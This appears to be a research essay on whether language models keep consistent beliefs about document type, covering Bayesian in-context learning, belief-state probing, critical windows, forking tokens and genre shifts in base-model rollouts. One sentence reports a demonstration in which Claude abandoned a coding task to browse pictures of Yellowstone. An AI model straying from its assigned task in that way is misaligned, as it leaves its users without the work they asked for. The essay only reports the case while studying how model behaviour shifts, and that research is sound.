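A document can change type partway through and still fit consistent beliefs about document type. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe documents that each have a fixed *concept*, while the text changes in an orderly way. The concept sets the rules of a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves between unseen states and produces tokens that depend on the state. Each move depends only on the current state. In their example, the concept is a Wikipedia biography, and the text moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation.

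A page on an amateur fiction site could also be a concept, with one state for the story and another for readers' comments. Suppose that such a page has a 5% chance of switching from story to comments after every 100 tokens of story, and never switches back. As in the earlier example of end-of-text markers at paragraph breaks, only about 13% of these pages would still be in the story state after 4,000 tokens. A model that assigned probability 1 to this concept from the first line would therefore switch to comments in the other 87% of its stories, without any change in that probability.

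The probability that the next passage is fiction falls steadily, but this doesn't show that the model's beliefs are inconsistent, because the martingale test applies to the type of the whole page, which hasn't changed. The copying and inference views are also compatible here, since a model can infer what kind of page it is on and then copy the way such pages unfold.

Xie and colleagues wanted to explain *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. A prompt might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then stop at "Marie Curie was". In an ordinary biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" wouldn't follow "German" like this, so the model has to recognise the concept the examples share despite the unnatural transitions between them. They proved that, under certain conditions, if a model fits its training distribution exactly, its most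 likely answer converges on the best answer for that concept as the number of examples grows.

The concept has to be one that the training distribution includes, and every state must be able to follow every other under it, so that no join is strictly impossible. The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not be much likelier under one concept than another, and the examples must begin roughly as text after a separator usually does. The main condition is that the evidence within each example outweighs the damage from the joins. For every wrong concept θ,

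Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(separator)

The left side sums how much better the true concept θ* predicts each token of one example than θ does. The right side bounds the error from the start of the example and from the separator. Similarly, a long story with an occasional odd token should remain a story if the ordinary sentences between the odd tokens favour "story" more strongly than the odd tokens count against it.

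To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, using five concepts. Transformers trained on it answered more accurately when prompts had more examples or longer ones. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer was right 60% of the time and a 16-layer one 85%. Transformers failed to learn from the examples in the prompt when the training documents all shared one concept, when those documents contained every possible transition at random, or when the prompt used a concept absent from training.

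A recurrent network, an older design, scored 96%, although its average loss on unseen documents was slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer's. Average loss is therefore a poor guide to how well a model identifies the concept.

Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points with the order of the same four examples. An ideal predictor for GINC could also respond to order, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next, so this variation doesn't necessarily show inconsistent beliefs. GINC would be good for testing the 4% limit, because anyone with its five hidden Markov models can compute the exact posterior at every token of a rollout and check whether it crosses from one concept to another too often.

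### Coin flips that drift

The best-known evidence against consistent beliefs comes from data in which order should not matter at all. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and has a language model generate the other 50. The order in which patients arrive carries no information, a property that statisticians call *exchangeability*. A Bayesian model of such data must satisfy

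P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

where each Z is one patient's result. The prediction for the next patient has to equal the prediction for a later one, averaged over all the results that the model might generate in between. If it doesn't, the model has changed its estimate by reading its own inventions.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave the models artificial data, had them generate more, and checked whether statistics of the generated data fell within the range expected from a standard Bayesian model.

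| Data | Items given | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, some with biased coins | 50 | 25 | mostly within the range, with GPT-4 as the main exception |
| The same | 50 | 100 | more frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | clear departures for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Sentences about patients' symptoms and disease | 80 | 40 | departures for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

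Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. On the coin flips, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. They suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason, so the result may be weaker evidence against Bayesian in-context learning in base models.

The test doesn't transfer directly to prose, because paragraphs are not exchangeable. The test's equation compares predictions about different items, which should match only when order doesn't matter. In prose, even a perfectly consistent model's predictions would drift, since "The end" should be more likely after 4,000 tokens than after 40. The test for genre shifts instead tracks the probability that the document is of a given type, because its type stays fixed throughout the text.

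Falck and colleagues also excluded some of the behaviour most relevant to genre shifts. They suppose that a model may maintain a belief about which task it is doing, such as continuing a list of data or taking part in a dialogue. A small chance of leaving the task at each step becomes large over a long text. They saw frequent failures in long samples, so they kept the samples short and made their checks robust to outliers, for instance by removing them. Those outliers could have included lists of coin flips that turned into something else.

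### Small inconsistencies and frequent shifts

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations but dispute their importance. They distinguish a model that obeys every rule of Bayesian prediction from one that predicts almost as well as a Bayesian would. The first must give the same answer when exchangeable data are reordered, and transformers often don't. The second must have a low *excess code length*, which is the extra surprise per token compared with the Bayesian prediction.

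This excess was small in their experiments. After 256 random binary digits, it was 0.020 bits for the next digit with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits with a 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 1 bit of surprise for a fair coin flip. They mixed a 1% uniform guess into the model's probabilities before computing these scores. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies of the digits so far, especially when the model had seen few digits.

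For most uses of a language model this is a good defence. It is much weaker for genre shifts, because a shift happens at most a few times in thousands of tokens and hardly affects the average. Suppose 2% of real stories change genre within 4,000 tokens and a model changes 20% of its stories, at similar places and into similar text. The excess is

0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.20) + 0.98 × log₂(0.98/0.80) ≈ 0.22 bits

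for the whole text, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. A model could change genre ten times too often and still look almost perfectly Bayesian by this measure.

In another reply, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to a more ordinary task. They had post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text. Because there were only a few options, they could read each option's probability directly at every step. In their example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the text with five answers that the model had given separately removed most of the drift.

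A level average is necessary for consistent beliefs but doesn't prove that a model has them. A model stuck in a loop, always answering "C", would show no drift. The probabilities can also settle at the wrong values. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when the researchers used its long runs of repeated answers. With five separate answers at the start, the figure returned to 78%. Two measurements of supposedly the same belief therefore disagreed widely, even though one had become stable. A similar disagreement about document type would count against the strict reading.

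*Martingale Score* (2025) uses another consequence of the same rule, that a belief's starting value should not predict the direction in which it changes. It applies this to models that reason about a question or debate it with a copy of themselves, and treats predictable changes as a sign of entrenched beliefs. For rollouts, a researcher could record the doubt at tokens 500 and 1,000. If doubt regularly rose in texts where it was low at token 500, the model would fail the test even if few of those texts had reached 50%.

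### Beliefs inside the network

All these tests use a model's outputs. The separate measurement of doubt could come from its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. For such data, an ideal predictor keeps a *belief state*, a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states, and updates it after each token x:

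η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of producing x while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator is the sum of the results, and dividing by it makes the new list sum to 1. On the fiction page above, the belief before a new passage might be 95% story and 5% comments. If the passage opens with a username that is 1,000 times as likely in comments as in a story, the belief moves to about 98% comments.

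In one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find a close copy of this fractal in 64-dimensional activations. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so it was not just an artifact of the regression.

They also used a process in which different belief states can predict the same next token. The distances between the network's internal representations matched the distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but those between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented differences that would affect only later tokens. A base model would need this ability to distinguish a novel from an exam paper while both are still telling the same story.

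Large models do something similar with data they have never seen. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of the letters F, Q and V generated by 40 hidden Markov models. A model had to work out which process it was reading and then track the hidden state, much as a reader of a web page must recognise what kind of page it is and which part they have reached. Its predictions improved for 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear regression recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief inside the network with a different one, the predictions usually changed to match.

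The models' outputs did not fully use these beliefs. For each family of processes, the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, regression on the activations gave better predictions than the model's output. Doubt measured inside a network might therefore follow the martingale rule more closely than the text the network generates.

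*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a changing document. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents that look like ordinary prose, while a hidden variable with eight states nudged the model's activations in one of eight directions. The states were arranged in a ring, and the variable stayed in each one for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbouring state. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents alone.

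Regression on the new model's activations recovered the ideal belief with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated. A model trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other state at random reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents, so most of the result came from recognising what each state looks like. Only the small difference of 0.08 reflects knowledge of which states tend to follow which. In a base model, the equivalent distinction would be between recognising a comment when it appears and knowing that comments tend to follow stories.

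### Why a story feature is not a posterior

Several groups have looked for representations of genre in language models. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to identify a text's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, on generated passages in five categories, such as narrative and code. The best score was 0.71 on web pages in eight categories, including news reports, personal blogs and discussions. Classifiers trained on the activations of a network with random weights did worse.

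In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate, after each sentence of a story, how well the text so far fitted various emotions and genres on a scale from 0 to 10. They could predict these ratings from the model's activations. The ratings are not probabilities, because one story can score 8 for adventure and 7 for another genre, while the probabilities of competing document types must add up to 1.

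The strongest evidence that such internal features affect what a model writes comes from Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*. They looked for parts of GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, including individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features, that are more active when a text is more story-like. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many components, few of which are active at once. They rated story-likeness from 1 to 5 by averaging scores for characters who experience events, a clear sequence of events and a vivid world.

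Switching off the selected features made all three models worse at predicting text, and the damage was greater for more story-like texts. Damage and story-likeness had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with almost zero for random features. The effect also appeared in texts that Gemma and Llama wrote when prompted for either a story or an explanation. Gemma's texts scored an average of 1.86 points lower for characters, compared with 0.36 points lower with the same number of random features switched off. For Llama, the drops were 1.53 and 0.06.

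In one test, Liu and colleagues prompted Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle. The intact model wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. When they switched off the features most closely linked to characters, the model explained that repairing a bicycle takes patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. The intervention had in effect changed the genre. But each intervention switched off hundreds of features, and the researchers used a decoding method that discourages repetition, not plain sampling. Automatically generated descriptions of some features mention only punctuation, so part of what they found may be the surface style of fiction.

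These features respond to how much a text resembles a story, which is different from the posterior probability that the document is of a particular type. For example, if an exam paper opens with "Read the passage and answer the questions below" and then quotes a story, the probability that the document is an exam paper should be close to 1 from the first line. The story features should still be active throughout the extract, because the model has to predict the words of a story. Similarly, a vivid news report may activate the features more strongly than a dull chapter of a novel.

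A researcher could test whether a feature tracks document type by comparing its values on the same extract placed after an exam instruction and after a chapter heading. If it does, the values should differ even where the next words are the same. To use the feature to measure doubt about document type, the researcher would also have to calibrate it on real documents, so that 2% of the passages with a reading of 2% came from something other than a novel.

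## Finding the point at which a rollout changes

A researcher can also estimate the model's uncertainty about the document type without looking inside the network, by cutting a rollout at some point and having the model continue it many times. If 30 of 100 continuations turn into exam questions, the probability of that change is about 30% at that point. Repeating this at different points can show where the change became likely, but it cannot test whether the model's beliefs are consistent.

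A change of genre might build up over many tokens, with the word "Questions" only completing it, or a single token might settle it. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a story that opens with Billy waking up in a hotel or in a spaceship, where that one word leads to very different stories. They point out that a person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. The finished text cannot show whether the change was gradual or sudden, because it contains only one of the paths the rollout could have taken.

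### Cutting a text and generating the rest again

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, wanted to explain sudden changes in what models do. In one of their examples, from an Anthropic demonstration, Claude stopped writing code to look at pictures of Yellowstone.

The method is to take a finished text, such as a story about a cat, remove the last part, and have the same model write a new ending. The new story will probably still be about a cat if the remaining text mentions the cat, but it may be about a dog if the cut removes the first mention. A *critical window* is a short stretch of text in which a feature, such as which animal the story is about, becomes settled.

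Their main theorem treats a model's output as a mixture of types of text, each with a fixed weight. To apply it to the lighthouse story, let A be exam papers that open with a story, let B be those exam papers together with ordinary stories, and let C be everything else. The theorem uses *total variation distance* (TV), which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose that for openings of a certain length

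TV(openings of A, openings of B) ≤ ε

TV(openings of B, openings of C) ≥ 1 − ε²

where ε is a small number. If the model then continues openings of A, the results satisfy

TV(continued texts, B) ≤ ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the weight of C divided by the weight of B. The continuations will therefore include stories and exam papers in nearly the proportions in which the model normally generates them, and almost no recipes. By this point the text has settled that there is a story, but not whether questions will follow.

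The proof has two steps. Openings of A and B are nearly indistinguishable and the same model continues both, so the results are nearly indistinguishable too, which contributes the first ε. The rest comes from the chance that the model continues an opening from B as something in C, which the second condition keeps low.

The theorem assumes that the same model, with the same settings, writes both the original text and the new ending. It assumes nothing about the types themselves, or about whether the model has learnt their real frequencies. If no length of opening meets both conditions, the theorem gives no information. It is also weak when B is rare. With ε = 0.05, the limit is about 0.09 if B makes up at least half of the output and 0.37 if it makes up 10%. At 1% the limit is above 3, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1. Starting from a prompt that is clearly a story avoids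 this problem, because C then has little weight.

### Why the windows can be narrow

In one example, Li, Karan and Chen represent work on a maths problem as a random walk. A strong solver steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The number of steps needed to tell them apart is proportional to 1/Δ² and doesn't depend on the length of the walk. By their formula, with ε = 0.009, the window is about 500 steps wide if Δ is 0.1 and about 32 if Δ is 0.4.

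A window can therefore be narrow compared with a long text and still cover hundreds of tokens. Its width depends on how differently the types are written. Historical fiction and dream fiction might differ only slightly in their choice of words for several pages. A story and an exam paper that quotes it are identical until the questions start, then become easy to distinguish within a few tokens. In Li, Karan and Chen's model of the Yellowstone example, coding and browsing are likewise identical up to some point and almost completely separate soon afterwards.

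None of this requires the model to have beliefs about document types, since a model that only copied pages of stories with comments underneath would have the same window. A rollout that goes from story to comments is one of those stories, and the window is where they start to differ from other stories.

One text can also have several windows, each narrowing the possibilities further. To test this, Li, Karan and Chen had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fill in five blanks, choosing between a pirate and a ninja, then a dog and a cat, and so on. They generated 10,000 texts to estimate how often the model would repeat its original answers if they cut a text at different places and had it continue from there. The probability of a repeat jumped at each choice, as the theory predicted.

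They then looked for windows in the ordinary reasoning of that model, Phi-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions. For 400 questions from each set, they cut each model's answer at a series of points and generated 100 new endings from each cut. They counted a window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 between one cut and the next. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 42.2% of Llama's answers had a window, as did 30.2% of Phi's and 16.6% of Qwen's. Answers with windows were less accurate in every case. The largest gap in accuracy was 73 percentage points, for Llama on a set of easy science questions.

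Between temperatures 0 and 1, the effect of temperature on how often windows occurred and how large they were differed from model to model. At temperature 0 there can be no windows, because regenerating from any cut produces the same text.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for changes at single tokens. They began with a *base path*, the text that results from always choosing the most likely token. At each position they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model read off the final answers. The *outcome distribution* at a position is then

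share of an outcome = Σ P(token | text so far) × share of that outcome after the token

where the sum runs over the tokens they tried. A *forking token* is one whose replacement by a likely alternative would greatly change this distribution.

In one case, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the base path continued with "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer, who was born on 19 June in a different year. Other forks occurred at tokens that look trivial, such as an opening bracket.

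The researchers used two statistical methods to find forks. *Change-point detection* measures how far the outcome distribution has moved from its starting point and fits separate straight lines to that distance, with breaks between them. They accepted a change point when the evidence favoured at least one break by more than 9 to 1. *Survival analysis* estimates how likely a rollout is to avoid every fork along the base path. If h is the total probability, at one token, of the alternatives that would greatly change the outcome, the chance of surviving that token is 1 − h, and the survival rate is the product of these chances over the whole text.

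They tested the completion version of GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, on about 30 examples per task:

| Task | Texts with at least one change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin flip | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Maths, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths, open answer (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
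| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Five-sentence stories (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |

Change points and survival rates were almost uncorrelated. A change point is a fork that the base path took, while a low survival rate means that the base path passed many forks without taking them. The coin-flip texts, for example, had a low survival rate but no change points. Survival is more relevant to genre shifts in a long rollout, where small chances of a shift add up.

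Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues also checked whether forks are just improbable tokens that change the direction of the text. They found a slight correlation in the opposite direction, with change points more common at likely tokens. This is weak evidence against the idea that forks are sampling errors, because a base path made of the most likely tokens contains few improbable ones.

### From answers to open-ended text

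Most of these outcomes were answers to questions. The exception was a tightly controlled story task, in which the model received the first sentence and had to finish with one of two given sentences. The outcome was which ending it used. Gradual drift from one ending to the other was much more common in this task than in the others. This suggests that stories may settle more slowly than answers do, although five-sentence stories are limited evidence.

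In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) applied a similar method to a more open-ended task, comparing the love stories that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about a nurse after different openings. When the opening didn't indicate the nurse's gender, the nurse was usually a woman in a relationship with a man. Openings that made the nurse male led to more same-sex couples, but some continuations of "nurse and his partner" made the nurse a woman by reinterpreting the sentence. A few words changed the whole distribution of stories, though individual continuations could still contradict them.

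Both of these models were post-trained. Base models may have more forks, and different kinds of forks, because their topics depend more on which tokens are sampled. Nobody appears to have published outcome distributions for document types in a base model.

Looking for places with high entropy takes less compute, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that this often picks out places where the alternatives mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". In a story, the model may give "She" and "Ines" similar probabilities as the next word even though the text would clearly still be a story with either one, so finding out whether the choice matters requires looking at the continuations.

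### An experiment with document types

To adapt the method, a researcher would take a rollout that changed genre, cut it at successive points and generate 100 continuations of 200 tokens from each. A classifier would label the type of document each continuation ends in. The rollout should be sampled at temperature 1, because a base model that always picks the most likely token would often get stuck in a loop. The continuations should use the same settings.

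Suppose that a story about Ines turns into exam questions after 1,200 tokens. With invented figures, the labels might be:

| Cut after token | What the text has just reached | Story | Exam questions | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | middle of a paragraph | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| 600 | end of a scene | 92 | 1 | 7 |
| 700 | middle of a paragraph | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| 905 | a stray "5" at the end of a line | 77 | 22 | 1 |
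| 1,100 | middle of a paragraph | 74 | 25 | 1 |
| 1,200 | end of a paragraph | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| 1,201 | "Questions" | 2 | 97 | 1 |

The curve shows that the stray number had already made exam questions much more likely before the word "Questions", where someone reading the finished text would probably place the change. The number presumably had this effect because exam papers often number the lines of an extract. It multiplied the odds of exam questions by about 28, and "Questions" then multiplied them by about 83. The first multiplier is very rough, because it depends on a count of one continuation in 100, which could easily have been none or three.

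Sampling noise can explain most of the smaller changes in the table. At shares of around 25%, two cuts with 100 continuations each have to differ by about 12 percentage points before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of noise in two post-trained models answering multiple-choice questions. The noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if each continuation is an independent draw. With hundreds of samples per position, the curves became smooth apart from a few sharp jumps.

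Wide gaps between cuts are a separate source of error. With 30 samples per position, the average error near a fork rose from 0.07 with cuts four tokens apart to 0.16 with cuts 16 tokens apart, at which point the method had effectively missed the fork. A lasting genre shift is easier to find. With cuts 64 tokens apart, a researcher could narrow a jump down to a single token by halving the interval that contains it six times. For a 4,000-token rollout, the first pass would require generating about 1.3 million tokens and the search another 120,000. This procedure would miss a rise that began and ended between two cuts.

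The curve would also show how early the model's probabilities shift before the text itself changes. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures this for questions with a fixed set of answers. It defines commitment as the point at which the model's probabilities settle on one answer, which can happen before the answer appears in the text. In the invented rollout, exam questions don't become more likely than a story until "Questions" appears, so by this definition the model didn't commit to them before that word.

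### What the four views predict

If the model copies pages that change partway, the probability of a change should rise at natural breaks and fall again when the story resumes, as it does at token 600 in the table. It should rise about as much as it does on real pages with similar openings. Because each continuation is 200 tokens long, those that start 150 tokens before the end of a scene will already include some changes at the break, so the classifier should also record where in each continuation the change falls.

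Under the inference view, the probability should jump right after a clue and stay high. A researcher could test this by deleting the "5" and continuing the edited text from token 1,100. If the share of exam questions fell from 25% to about 1%, the "5" caused the rise. If it stayed near 25%, something else in the preceding 200 tokens must have raised it.

If sampling errors accumulate, the share of continuations that are incoherent or of no clear type should rise slowly over hundreds of tokens, with no large jump at any one token. Under the combined account, an error makes the text odd and the model then infers what the text is, so there should be a jump like the one after the "5". To distinguish this from inference based on ordinary clues, the researcher would need to know how improbable the token before the jump was. If jumps mostly follow tokens that human writers would almost never use,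 sampling errors are starting the shifts.

A token that is merely surprising may have a different effect from one that also fits another genre. Without changing the text, G. and Lindsey raised the entropy of Llama's predictions by pushing its activations towards the pattern that normally accompanies a surprising token. Doing this in the middle of a story would test whether surprise alone makes exam questions more likely. If the inference view is right, it should have little effect on genre, because nothing in the text suggests an exam.

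If packing explains the shift, the curve should not change until an end-of-text marker appears. Continuations from a cut just before the marker should either extend the story or produce a marker. The 100 continuations from a cut just after it should be of many unrelated types, in roughly the same proportions whatever story came before. This prediction applies only to models trained without a document mask.

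### Classifier errors

Even a good classifier could hide the start of a rise. Suppose it labels 3% of ordinary story passages as something else and recognises 90% of real changes. If it reports changes in 8% of continuations, the true share is

(0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 5.7%

This correction works only if the error rates are the same throughout the rollout, which they may not be. A story that moves into a classroom could look more like an exam paper without changing genre, and the curve would then show a false rise. Readers should check for this by labeling some continuations from every part of the rollout.

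The list of types can also create false forks. The method used by Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues wrongly counted answers as separate outcomes when they differed only in wording. The types "readers' comments" and "forum replies" could cause the same problem. Hiding the earlier text from the classifier would stop a stray "5" from influencing the label, but the classifier might then mistake an author's note for a story told in the first person.

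### Studying only the rollouts that changed

Collecting striking genre shifts and studying what came before them can make a chance event look as if it had been building up. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrated this problem with simulated animal populations. Nothing in the simulations pushed the populations towards extinction, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. Just before collapsing, these populations tended to show rising variance and rising autocorrelation, two commonly used signs that a system is approaching a tipping point. The signs appeared because a population could collapse only through an unusual run of losses, which looked like the approach to a tipping point.

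Suppose every rollout starts with a 2% chance of shifting genre and ending as an exam paper. In the 2% that do, this probability has to climb to 100%, so anyone who studied only those rollouts would see a rise every time. The rise alone is therefore no evidence of gradual preparation, but its shape still shows whether the probability rose in one jump or in many small steps.

Adding rollouts that nearly changed would not solve the problem. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) found that any large chance deviation can look like a warning, whether or not a collapse follows. If the probability of a story switching to exam questions reached 30% and then fell back, the text before the peak would seem to lead up to a switch just as much as it does in a story that did switch.

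Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with a complete set of repeated runs avoid this mistake. Ecologists can rarely repeat a lake's history, but a researcher with a base model can generate 1,000 rollouts from the same opening. If 20 of them changed genre, the researcher could compare these with 20 chosen at random from the rest, each cut at the position where one of the first 20 changed. Suppose 8 of the 20 that changed had an odd token in the 100 tokens before the change. If 7 of the other 20 had one in the 100 tokens before the cut, this would be little evidence that odd tokens lead to genre changes.

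The full set of rollouts also provides a check on the method. If the same settings produce both the rollouts and their continuations, cutting and continuing doesn't change the overall distribution of texts. The share that changes genre by a fixed length, averaged over all 1,000 rollouts, should therefore be the same wherever the cuts fall. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this rule. When a reasoning model's answers were regenerated from the 200th token, accuracy was much lower than when they were regenerated from the 25th. The model locking into a path, which is the paper's explanation, cannot by itself lower the average, so a difference in settings or in how the researchers selected the original answers is a likelier cause. A similar drop or rise in the genre experiment would be a reason to check the sampling code before interpreting the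 curves.

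## What text generated from an empty prompt shows about the prior

A researcher can also have the model write 1,000 documents from an empty prompt. If 300 are blog posts and 4 are short stories, it is disputed whether this means the model's prior is 30% for blog posts and 0.4% for short stories.

Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. A model that matched those frequencies exactly would produce each kind of document as often as it occurs in the training set. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024), a blog post, argues that sampling many texts from an empty prompt should therefore reveal the shape of the training data, at least until the model's own mistakes lead it away from that data. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They compared passages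 generated by SmolLM, a family of small models with public training data, with the most similar passages in that data. Unprompted text was closer to the training data than text that continued a 1,000-token opening.

That result is weaker support than it seems, because the similarity score doesn't account for the proportions of different kinds of text. A model that generated only software licences would score very well.

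If the program samples at temperature 1 without truncation, the counts estimate how probable each document type is when the model has only a start token as input, which is the prior in a narrow sense. It is less clear that the counts match the mix of documents in the training data, or that they help predict what a story will turn into.

### Shares of tokens and shares of openings

Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 web pages of 500 tokens each and 5,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Each source supplies 500 million tokens, so books make up half of the tokens but only about 0.5% of the documents. A model that had learnt this training set perfectly would start a book in about one of every 200 texts it generated from an empty prompt. Someone who knew only that half the tokens came from books might think the model had a strong bias against them.

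The way developers prepare the data changes both figures, sometimes by very different amounts:

| Preparation | Books' share of tokens | Books' share of document openings |
|---|---|---|
| Every text used once | 50% | 0.5% |
| Every book used twice | 67% | 1.0% |
| Every book stored as 20 separate chapters | 50% | 9.1% |

Since every web page in this example ends after 500 tokens, any longer rollout would be a book, although the model rarely starts one.

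When the data is cut into windows of 2,048 tokens, about 244,000 windows, or half of the total, begin in a book. Only two or three of those begin at a book's first word.

This matters because even an empty prompt has to contain at least one token, and the result depends on where that token appeared in training. Suppose a developer puts a beginning-of-text token at the start of every window and an end-of-text marker after every document. Given the beginning-of-text token, the model should produce text from a book about half the time, usually starting in the middle. Given the marker, it should start a new book 0.5% of the time. Both predictions would be correct. If the developer instead puts the beginning-of-text token at the start of every document, the two results should be much closer. They could still differ when the marker comes in the middle of a rollout, because the input then includes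 the earlier document, which a document mask would have hidden during training.

The opening tokens can also affect which stage of training a post-trained model's output resembles. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that a model given only its chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message, produced text resembling its post-training examples.

### Base models given only a start token

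The most useful data on base models come from *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, in which Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied how often models reproduce their training data when nobody is trying to make them do it. In one setting, they gave three base models only a start token and drew 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens from each. In others, they added one common word, such as "The", or prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of randomly chosen training documents.

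They did not sort the texts by document type, but they did count those that looked like code. A text qualified if at least three of its lines, and at least 30% of them, had features such as braces or import statements, or if fewer than half of its characters were letters. The results for two of the models were:

| Model | Start token only | Start token and one common word | First 50 tokens of a training document |
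|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (32 billion parameters) | 82.3% | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| Comma (7 billion parameters) | 29.2% | 8.9% | 47.1% |

The last column roughly shows how common code-like text is among the training documents, since a model that continues a program usually writes more of the program. If unprompted texts followed the training documents, the first column should be similar to the last. It is about five times as high for OLMo 3 and well below the last column for Comma.

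The sampling settings may explain part of the gap. Barmina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95, and a temperature below 1 favours document types that always open the same way. Suppose that 20% of documents are coding exercises that all begin with the same token, while the other 80% begin with 80 different words, each with a probability of 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, the program would begin a coding exercise 47% of the time, because

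0.2^(1/0.7) / (0.2^(1/0.7) + 80 × 0.01^(1/0.7)) ≈ 0.47

At temperature 0, the model would begin a coding exercise every time. Coding exercises made up much of what OLMo 3 reproduced. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 unprompted texts, chosen largely for their long matches with the training data, and 72 contained coding exercises or other code. Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 with no truncation would show how much of the 82.3% comes from the sampling settings.

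Output from the third model, DFM Decoder, suggests that recent training affects unprompted text more than its share of the training tokens would predict. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them Danish. Comma had already trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of English text, so Danish made up about 1% of the total. Yet given only a start token, DFM Decoder mostly wrote Danish. A count of its unprompted texts would therefore be a poor guide to its training data as a whole, though perhaps a fair guide to the final stage.

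The middle column also shows how quickly evidence shifts a model away from its prior. In OLMo 3, adding one common word cut the odds of code-like text by a factor of about 38. A study that starts its texts with a phrase, even a neutral one, therefore does not measure the prior.

### Neutral phrases and the topics of 16 models

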